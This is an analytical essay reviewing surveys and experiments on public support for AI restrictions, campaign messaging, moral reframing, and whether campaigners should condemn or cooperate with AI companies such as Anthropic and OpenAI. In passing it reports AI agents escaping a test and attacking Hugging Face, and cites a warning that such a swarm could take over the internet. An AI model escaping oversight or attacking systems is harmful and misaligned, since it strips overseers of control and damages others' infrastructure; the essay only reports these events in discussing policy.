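The same voters gave stricter answers when they only had to agree or disagree with a statement. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which could mean an indefinite ban on superintelligence. The statement was easy to agree with because it mentioned no downsides. But the voters' answers may be consistent, because the ban in the table would stop every system more powerful than today's, and a person can want better AI without wanting superhuman AI.

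The data centre question is the clearest example because the wording of the ban was identical both times. When the alternative included safeguards, such as retraining for workers, support for the ban fell by 19 points from 57 percent, and more voters would accept a local data centre than refuse one. A campaigner and a developer could therefore each truthfully report a result that favours their side.

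The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a superintelligence ban, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette reports that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. More than a third must therefore have supported both, which was possible because respondents rated each policy separately. Some people will agree with almost any policy when asked about each one separately. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, their most popular option, so at least a few must have supported both.

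The institute's figure of 64 percent who want superintelligence to wait also combines the 30 percent of the sample who said nobody should ever develop it with about 34 percent who would accept it once developers had shown it was safe. Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI might bring enormous benefits and might follow human-level AI within weeks. The second claim could alarm anyone who had never heard it.

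Majorities of Americans supported permanent-sounding bans before most of these campaigns began. In a 2023 survey, 63 percent supported banning AI smarter than humans and 69 percent supported banning sentient AI (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). The researchers work mostly at the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to new kinds of minds. Yet only 49 percent of respondents that year thought AI development was too fast, and 30 percent thought the pace was fine. More people may have supported the bans than objected to the pace because banning a hypothetical machine takes nothing away from anyone today.

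*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same survey and separated soft measures, such as slowing development, from strong ones, such as bans. People who trusted the government more, or saw more risk in AI, tended to support both kinds. People who trusted AI companies tended to support neither. These are correlations, but they suggest that campaigners who say politicians have sold out to the industry may weaken support for restrictions, because listeners who believe them may see less point in giving those politicians new powers.

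Academic researchers who aren't campaigning on the issue also find a preference for caution, though a less lopsided one. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. They asked respondents to choose between pairs of imaginary policies with randomly varied features, then used the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. Respondents chose policies that put safety first more often than policies that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points. Whether governments or companies made the rules mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it was too weak to rule out chance. The 12-point gap is far smaller than the one in the American poll, where the split was 78 to 8 percent, partly because the alternative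 here was another kind of regulation.

### Jobs, children and extinction

The Seismic Foundation, which tries to involve the public in AI risk, ran the best-known test of which reasons would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and extinction. Respondents saw 15 sets of four messages. From each set, they picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to do something, such as signing a petition.

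Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and ranked last or second-to-last with most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from studies of other subjects and have not tested them on AI.

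Forcing people to choose usefully prevents them from calling every message excellent, but it also means some theme has to come last, even if all six would work. The test had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show that the winning messages would persuade anybody. People are also poor at predicting what would make them act. In the foundation's own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

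Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score rose to zero, meaning that people picked the remaining messages as best and worst about equally often. Different messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

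People take extinction seriously as a reason for restricting AI when they rate each reason separately. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 66 percent called humanity's potential extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, tied for the highest rating among six risks. Sixty-one percent called mass unemployment a good reason not to develop human-level AI. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk also made readers rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. So a person can consider extinction a good reason for caution and still find a message about her daughter's chatbot more likely to persuade her to attend a meeting.

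### Messages assigned at random

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three statements about AI and automation attributed to an invented politician.

The pessimistic statement predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one said the future was uncertain and promised to do some of both. The table shows how each group differed from the control group, in percentage points.

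| Statement | Politicians should intervene (64% in control group) | Willing to sign a petition (45% in control group) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement persuaded people that politicians should act, but it did not make them more willing to act themselves. This may be because most respondents already expected AI to destroy jobs, which left little room for the statement to change their minds. Its effect on worries about job losses came mostly from people who had started out optimistic.

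"Intervene" is a loose measure of support for restriction, because subsidies for AI are also an intervention. When the researchers asked about particular policies, all three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, even the optimistic one (though its effect was borderline statistically significant). Just reading about the subject may have mattered as much as the slant. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government had happened in between and may have weakened the effects.

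Knowledge of technology may affect how people respond to a warning about jobs. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko in which a frame about AI replacing workers raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

Environmental messages similarly had a large effect on beliefs and a small one on support for policy. In a preregistered experiment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, its energy use and emissions, or nothing. The negative text lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 29.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. The positive text raised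 ratings of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points, and its effect on support for regulation was not statistically significant.

Even the 5.4-point rise is uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted a rise and tested only for one, which gave a P value of 0.027. A test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The negative text discussed only the environment, but it also made people 10.5 points gloomier about what AI will do to humanity in general. Campaigners who talk about electricity may therefore affect how people see AI as a whole. It made almost no difference whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist. The regulation in question was environmental, so the experiment can't show whether complaints about energy would win support for limits on which systems companies may build.

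### Insiders' warnings and a real attack

The source of a warning seemed to matter more in a set of focus groups in the summer of 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to scripts about AI. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

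For the August round, the firm replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping from a test and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that participants stopped treating the danger as fearmongering. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' idea that extinction is too abstract to move people, and it suggests starting from something that has happened.

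The firm did not publish figures, give the number of participants or name a sponsor, and it did not assign scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which was much better received. Any of these changes could explain some of the difference, so the result is a good hypothesis to test in an experiment.

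Participants had already supported the six rules that Engagious proposed, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Convincing them of the danger may therefore add little support for such rules. It might matter much more for a superintelligence ban, which was not among the six. Conservatives preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that officials would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

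### Audiences that know the argument

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the responses of 89 audience members who answered the same questions before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

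The talk appears to have changed newcomers' estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The paper's abstract emphasizes a rise in the median estimate from 50 to 70 percent, but respondents chose between broad ranges, so a few people moving up one range can shift the median by 20 points.

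The Harvard audience was not typical. When another team asked AI researchers a very similar question in 2023, their median answer was 5 percent. The Harvard participants were volunteers who chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. The study had no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced. Kestin and Soares also did not ask whether anyone wanted a ban or planned to do anything about the risk.

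Experts have proved harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, 87 of whom continued past the reading. Each read one of four randomly assigned passages: the AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern, Bill Joy's essay of 2000, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading. Field found no significant change in the ratings from any passage, although participants considered Russell's the most plausible.

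Arguments may still sometimes work on experts. With about 22 people per passage, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only a difference of at least about one point on Field's five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from a few minutes' reading. Only about a tenth of the people he invited took part, so people with firm opinions may also be overrepresented.

### Hearing the other side

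Most of these tests present a message without opponents' replies, which probably makes it look more effective than it would be in a legislative fight. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement comes closest to a two-sided message. It still raised demand for intervention but made people less willing to sign anything, perhaps because some decided to wait until the uncertainty cleared up. At Harvard, the moderator put objections to Soares for about half an hour and estimates still rose, but the audience was already sympathetic.

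Engagious also tested a script in favour of AI, but listeners did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. The firm calls the script's arguments weak, so it may not have made the strongest case for AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83 percent of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop human-level AI. This suggests that a credible case could do well, although people who accept that reason may still doubt that the cures will come.

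Michael Horowitz's experiments on autonomous weapons suggest that the race frame may be harder to counter. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners may therefore persuade them more easily by asking for a treaty than by asking for a national ban.

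### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position in terms of the audience's values, whereas campaigners usually argue from their own. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer developed the idea from moral foundations theory, which contrasts liberal and conservative values.

In a 2013 paper, Feinberg and Willer found that American environmental messages mostly appealed to harm and care. When people read a message about purity instead, with pictures of filthy air and contaminated drinking water, the difference between conservatives' and liberals' environmental attitudes largely disappeared. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), they reported that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument based on fairness. Liberals became more supportive of military spending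 when they read that the armed forces reduce inequality. When Feinberg and Willer asked participants to write an argument that would persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten appealed to that side's values.

Nobody seems to have properly tested moral reframing on AI restrictions. A proper test would describe one restriction, such as a superintelligence ban, and randomly assign liberals and conservatives to read different moral arguments for it. A fairness argument could be that a few executives have no right to gamble with everyone's lives, and a loyalty argument could be that a nation should never hand its defence to a machine that owes it nothing. A third group would read only the description of the ban. Reframing would have worked if each side supported the ban more after reading the argument that matched its values. To rule out ordinary persuasion, the researchers would have to keep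 the factual claims in the arguments as similar as possible, which is difficult when a moral argument depends on particular facts.

The evidence that conservatives and liberals respond to different framings is weak. In the Seismic Foundation's test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls. Both results fit the idea that conservatives respond to security arguments. But the message "AI is dehumanising", which sounds like an appeal to purity and so might be expected to do better with conservatives, did slightly better with liberals in the dial tests.

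Reframing may also do less to raise support for AI restrictions, because there is little partisan gap to close. Feinberg and Willer chose issues on which the parties were far apart. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, however, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred safety standards to no regulation, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to which kinds of AI regulation people preferred. An argument fitted to conservative values might still help with a stricter proposal, such as a ban, or make people who already agree care more.

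### Agreement, concern, salience and action

The studies seem to contradict each other about extinction and about how easily people change their minds, but they mostly measured different things.

| Study | Design | Run by campaigners? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Random assignment, 11,418 people | No | Demand for intervention; stated willingness to sign |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Random assignment, 2,142 people | No | Beliefs; support for environmental regulation |
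| Field | Random assignment, 87 volunteer experts | No, but an AI safety fellowship paid for it | Beliefs about risk |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Ranking of messages, 1,063 people, no control group | Yes | Which message people find most compelling |
| Engagious | Focus groups of unknown size | Unknown | Reactions while listening |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after, 89 volunteers, no control group | Yes, the speaker was a co-author | Estimated risk; agreement that it is a priority |

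Agreement is the easiest of these to get. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 percent approved of a guaranteed off switch, but people can approve of one in seconds without ever having thought about it before. Respondents give up nothing by approving, just as they give up nothing by saying they refuse to consider benefits. Concern about AI is also widespread, and a single text can increase it. Extinction messages do reasonably well on both agreement and concern, which is why the Harvard survey and the Future of Life Institute's ratings look encouraging to people who campaign on extinction.

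Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, and AI's salience has been low. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Around 60 percent worried about losing control of AI, but respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This matters because a legislator can safely ignore a large majority that votes on other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when few people care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials mostly decide it.

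None of the message tests in the table measured salience, so they can't show whether talking about jobs would make AI a higher priority for people. The foundation's best evidence on this comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure, as the researchers concede, and the rise coincided with a real event, not a change in framing. AI may also have become a higher priority since then. In June 2026, 74 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected it to become a more important political issue, but that doesn't show they would base their votes on it.

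Action is the hardest response to get. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, nearly 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign a petition. At the end of the survey, the researchers gave them a link to the petition they had chosen, but only about 3 percent of the sample signed. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so even this experiment can't show which message, if any, led someone to sign.

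## Should campaigners condemn AI companies or work with them?

Some AI companies that campaigners want to restrict also speak of danger and responsibility, and sometimes ask for rules themselves. Some campaigners see these companies as allies, though ones with an awkward stake in the outcome. Others think any praise helps the companies delay legislation. Who is right depends partly on what the companies have done after using moral language.

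### OpenAI's vocabulary

Wilfley and colleagues' study, which found "ethics" in only 16 articles on OpenAI's website, also tracked the company's vocabulary from December 2015 to July 2025. The researchers grouped words into 75 concepts, counting "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one, and totalled each concept by year. They also read the articles and publications that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

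| Mentions on OpenAI's website | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Alignment | 2 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Responsible | 3 | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Risk | 11 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safety | 30 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |

The totals aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year, so more publishing may explain part of the growth. Some words also changed meaning. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017 because AI researchers use it for the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Comparing words within a single year is more reliable. In 2024, OpenAI mentioned safety about 98 times for every mention of ethics.

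Most mentions of ethics were incidental. The article that mentioned ethics most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose job title at Uber had included "Ethics". OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in its research publications (31 of 180), and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

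Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, which favours technical staff over the people whom AI affects. They also find "significant ethics washing", meaning that the company uses ethics to protect its reputation. Their counts don't support either conclusion very well. The website didn't mention ethics before 2019, so there was little to absorb, and OpenAI almost never uses the word, so it can hardly be protecting its reputation that way. Critics could instead accuse the company of using "safety" to protect its reputation, but they would have to compare what OpenAI said about safety with what it did, which Wilfley and colleagues leave to later research.

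### From a pledge to pause to a call for pacing

Anthropic's moral language is easier to check because the company promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Evan Hubinger argued that year that such policies were "pauses done right", because a company names in advance the conditions under which it will stop.

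Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. The third version of its policy no longer requires it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, counts this change against the company. Anthropic can reply with the usual objection to pausing alone, but the old promise mattered most in a close race, since a company that is far ahead gives up much less by waiting.

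In July, employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked for slower work but committed no company to it, since employees can't make that decision. Dario Amodei then used the letter's title as the name of his own goal. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

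- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, though Sam Altman soon said that OpenAI would match that commitment. The second step depends on governments, partly because some agreements between competitors would face legal obstacles. Amodei also said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

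The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The four promises do not limit what a company may build or how fast. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary for now, though its text says that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or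 single testing method.

### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic acted fairly quickly on evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, except that Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly dispute a removal. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

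This is a real change, because an evaluator who can publish bad news is much more useful than one who can only report it to the company. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to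 make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at about 60 to 90 days.

The six-week delay is short by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. The blog Tech Trenches also notes in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. However, Anthropic had mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this sceptical blogger believes that something was delayed.

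Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These releases are compatible with pacing as Amodei defines it, but customers have not yet had to wait for much.

### Three readings

Amodei may mean what he says. He explains why he changed his mind about slowing down. In 2023, he argues, models were so limited that studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models can teach researchers a great deal. The attack in July gave him another reason. On this reading, Anthropic does less than it would like because it would otherwise fall behind less careful competitors.

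Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, thinks the worry is sincere but mixed with self-interest and elitism. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), he argues that evolution left people with some motives that serve themselves and others that serve their group, that life in large societies puts these further out of balance, and that people hide the conflict from themselves with a flattering account of why they act.

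This is a plausible account of human beings, but it applies to everyone, as Goertzel accepts, so it can't show that Amodei's call is more self-serving than Goertzel's criticism of it. It also fits badly with Goertzel's title, which suggests that someone planned for the slowdown to fail, because people who deceive themselves don't need such a plan.

In *Counterfeit righteousness*, Kampmark (2026) suspects that Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, which came a few days apart, were parts of a coordinated front. The timing is weak evidence, because the July attack had given both men a reason to speak. Anthropic is also unlikely to have arranged Coxon's accusation that it was gambling with people's lives. Kampmark is more convincing about Amodei's second step, in which democracies set the standards among themselves. He sees no reason for this, since a small elite has controlled AI development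 in every kind of country. He also notes how much Amodei fears a Chinese lead. If the United States must stay ahead, American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

The third reading is that pacing displaces stronger demands. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writes that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". If developers build an uncontrollable system in 2030 instead of 2028, people gain two years and then face the same danger. "Nothing" is too strong, because Amodei wants to use the time to make the systems safer. Whether he or Miotti is right depends on how much researchers could achieve in that time, and on whether anybody would stop if they failed.

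Miotti worries that milder measures could displace a ban, even if the companies don't intend them to. Legislators already had a proposed ban before them when Amodei offered a milder response to the same fear. Similarly, an official who has signed an accord with the companies can tell voters that he has acted.

### Conduct that would tell the readings apart

Support for regulation doesn't distinguish a sincere company from a selfish one. A company that fears disaster wants rules that bind its competitors, and so does a company that expects to comply more cheaply than they can. Accepting a disadvantage that competitors don't share is better evidence of sincerity. Amodei says that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Even this evidence is not conclusive, as Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations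 forced some of the company's decisions, in ways the public could not always see. The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November did not obviously hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose about 7 percent that morning, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

Asking Amodei about a pause that binds everyone is more revealing, because he should welcome one if competition is all that holds him back. Mowshowitz repeats Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say so if that is his view. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, instead calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, and these two reasons would still apply if every rival stopped. So he may sincerely disagree with campaigners about the goal, rather than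 lack the courage to pursue it.

The evidence on displacement is mixed. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, and Mowshowitz doubted that it was clearly better than no bill. In November, however, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. If Anthropic now lobbies for such a law, and doesn't use its own proposals to argue against stricter ones, the displacement reading will look weaker.

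Another test comes in January. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment. Suppose that METR reports the safety work is not ready, and that a competitor is about to release a better model. If Anthropic delays training, it will have done something its policy no longer requires. If it starts training, campaigners will have good reason to trust only promises that someone else can enforce.

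### Stigma or procedure

Some campaigners would rather make AI companies disreputable than wait for a law. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI development sooner than regulation could. If people came to see building superintelligence as shameful, engineers would refuse the jobs and investors would put their money elsewhere, without a legislature first having to agree on a definition.

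Food offers a good precedent. British supermarkets began removing genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand products in 1998, and most of the large chains had followed by the end of 1999. They did this because they feared losing customers, not because a law required it. Shoppers couldn't taste the difference, whereas chatbot users would notice if they lost the chatbot. Stigma against smoking, which people enjoyed and found hard to give up, took decades to build.

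Amodei's account gives some support to the idea that reputation influences AI companies. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it. But this works because recruits compare companies. If campaigners condemn all of them equally, no company gains by behaving better than the rest. Stigma also most affects people who care what campaigners think, so it may drive conscientious engineers out and leave the others in charge. And its effects can fade, as they did when Google dropped the weapons promise its employees had won.

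Their opponents within the safety movement think that demanding a pause may be good policy but is bad politics. They point to people in Britain who oppose new housing. These people rarely ask for a ban on building, because developers have needed planning permission since 1947, and objections and reviews can stop a project. On this view, campaigners should demand that companies prove their systems safe, which sounds reasonable to almost everyone. Polling gives this some support. The research group Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25 percent would oppose it, while 70 percent wanted AI regulated and 21 percent did not.

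Housing is an imperfect comparison, since builders have less power than AI companies and no government thinks it is in a race to build houses. The demands may also differ less than they seem to. If nobody can prove that a powerful system is safe, a rule that requires proof amounts to a pause, and the companies' lawyers will recognize this. Campaigners against modified crops openly opposed the technology, and their condemnation gave officials a motive to pause it through the approval system. European governments stopped approving new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, largely because the public was hostile.

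### The charge of hidden beliefs

In 2023, a bitter argument broke out over whether to make a popular demand or an honest one. Connor Leahy and Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of lying. Leahy then ran a small AI company, Conjecture, and wanted development to stop. The two had met many people who privately thought a halt would be best but infeasible, and who publicly supported something milder to be taken seriously. In their view, hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.

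They also described the damage, saying that when they asked for a halt, people told them that most safety experts disagreed. Their main example was responsible scaling policies. Safety advocates had praised these policies in public, and Amodei had used his company's to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

Readers objected that supporting a second-best policy isn't lying. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15, as long as she doesn't deny wanting $20. Another reader asked whether most of the accused believed in a halt, and feared that honest disagreement would look like secret dishonesty. Both objections are fair, but they don't excuse evasive answers to direct questions. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to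 humanity's continued existence. Altman talked about jobs, and when pressed on his worst fear, he said only that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world".

Leahy and Gabe's practical warning has looked more convincing since February 2026, when advocates who had accepted a company's conditional promise to stop, instead of demanding a halt, found that the company could withdraw it. They could have protected themselves, and answered the charge of lying, by saying that they wanted a halt and would support the company's policy in the meantime.

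### Radical flanks

Sociologists call the more extreme groups in a movement its radical flank. These groups might help moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole movement look dangerous. In 1984, Herbert Haines found evidence that they can help. Outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations had grown as other Black activists became more militant in the 1960s. Donors may have had other reasons to give more in those years, so later researchers turned to experiments.

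In two online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg presented 2,772 people with moderate and radical groups from the animal rights and climate movements. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but people supported that group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

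Radical tactics tend to reduce support for the groups that use them. In six experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published in 2020, people supported movements less when those movements blocked highways or vandalised property. In five of the six, they also became less supportive of the cause. Violence may do more harm to a movement. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mass nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that having armed groups alongside them did not, on average, make success more likely. Campaigns with such groups also tended to have fewer participants.

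Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest, and some of the researchers worked for Social Change Lab, which studies protest to help social movements.

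These findings carry over to AI only in part. Many supporters of a ban hope that their demand will make milder rules look moderate. The 2022 experiments give little support for this, since an extreme demand without extreme tactics had no such effect. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the tactics the researchers tested. But the participants in those studies already knew that the animal rights and climate movements contained different groups. People who have barely heard of an AI safety movement may blame all of it for what one group does.

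It is also unclear which group would look moderate beside radical AI campaigners. In the climate movement, Friends of the Earth gained from the contrast with Just Stop Oil. Next to a bill that would imprison people for building superintelligence, Anthropic may be the group that looks moderate. If so, radical campaigners would help Amodei's version of pacing, which they think is inadequate, at least as much as they helped other campaigners.

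### Conviction and compromise

Condemning companies may also make campaigners less willing to compromise. In a study of American attitudes published in 2017, the political scientist Timothy Ryan found that people who saw an issue in moral terms were more likely to oppose compromise, punish politicians who compromised, and give up material gains, on economic as well as social issues. In 2005, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that small groups whose members disagreed about a moral issue were less cooperative and were worse at agreeing even on a procedure for settling it. This is discouraging for AI, where much of the argument is about procedures, such as who certifies a system and who may lift a ban.

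Experiments by Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues, published in 2022, come closest to the AI debate. About 4,750 Americans took part in three studies, whose topics included crime surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Some participants read moral arguments against the technology, some read non-moral arguments, and a control group read neither. Both kinds of argument were persuasive, but the moral ones made people see the issue in more moral terms and less willing to compromise, while the non-moral ones made people see it in less moral terms.

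The effect might differ for superintelligence, which is harder to picture than a hiring algorithm. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that moral arguments can win people over and also make them less willing to compromise. That unwillingness helps campaigners if the compromise on offer would leave the danger in place, as Miotti thinks pacing would. But if a legislature offers a compulsory 90-day wait and evaluators with the power to publish their findings, it becomes a handicap, because supporters who have learned to see the companies as evil may call the deal a betrayal and punish the politicians who voted for it.
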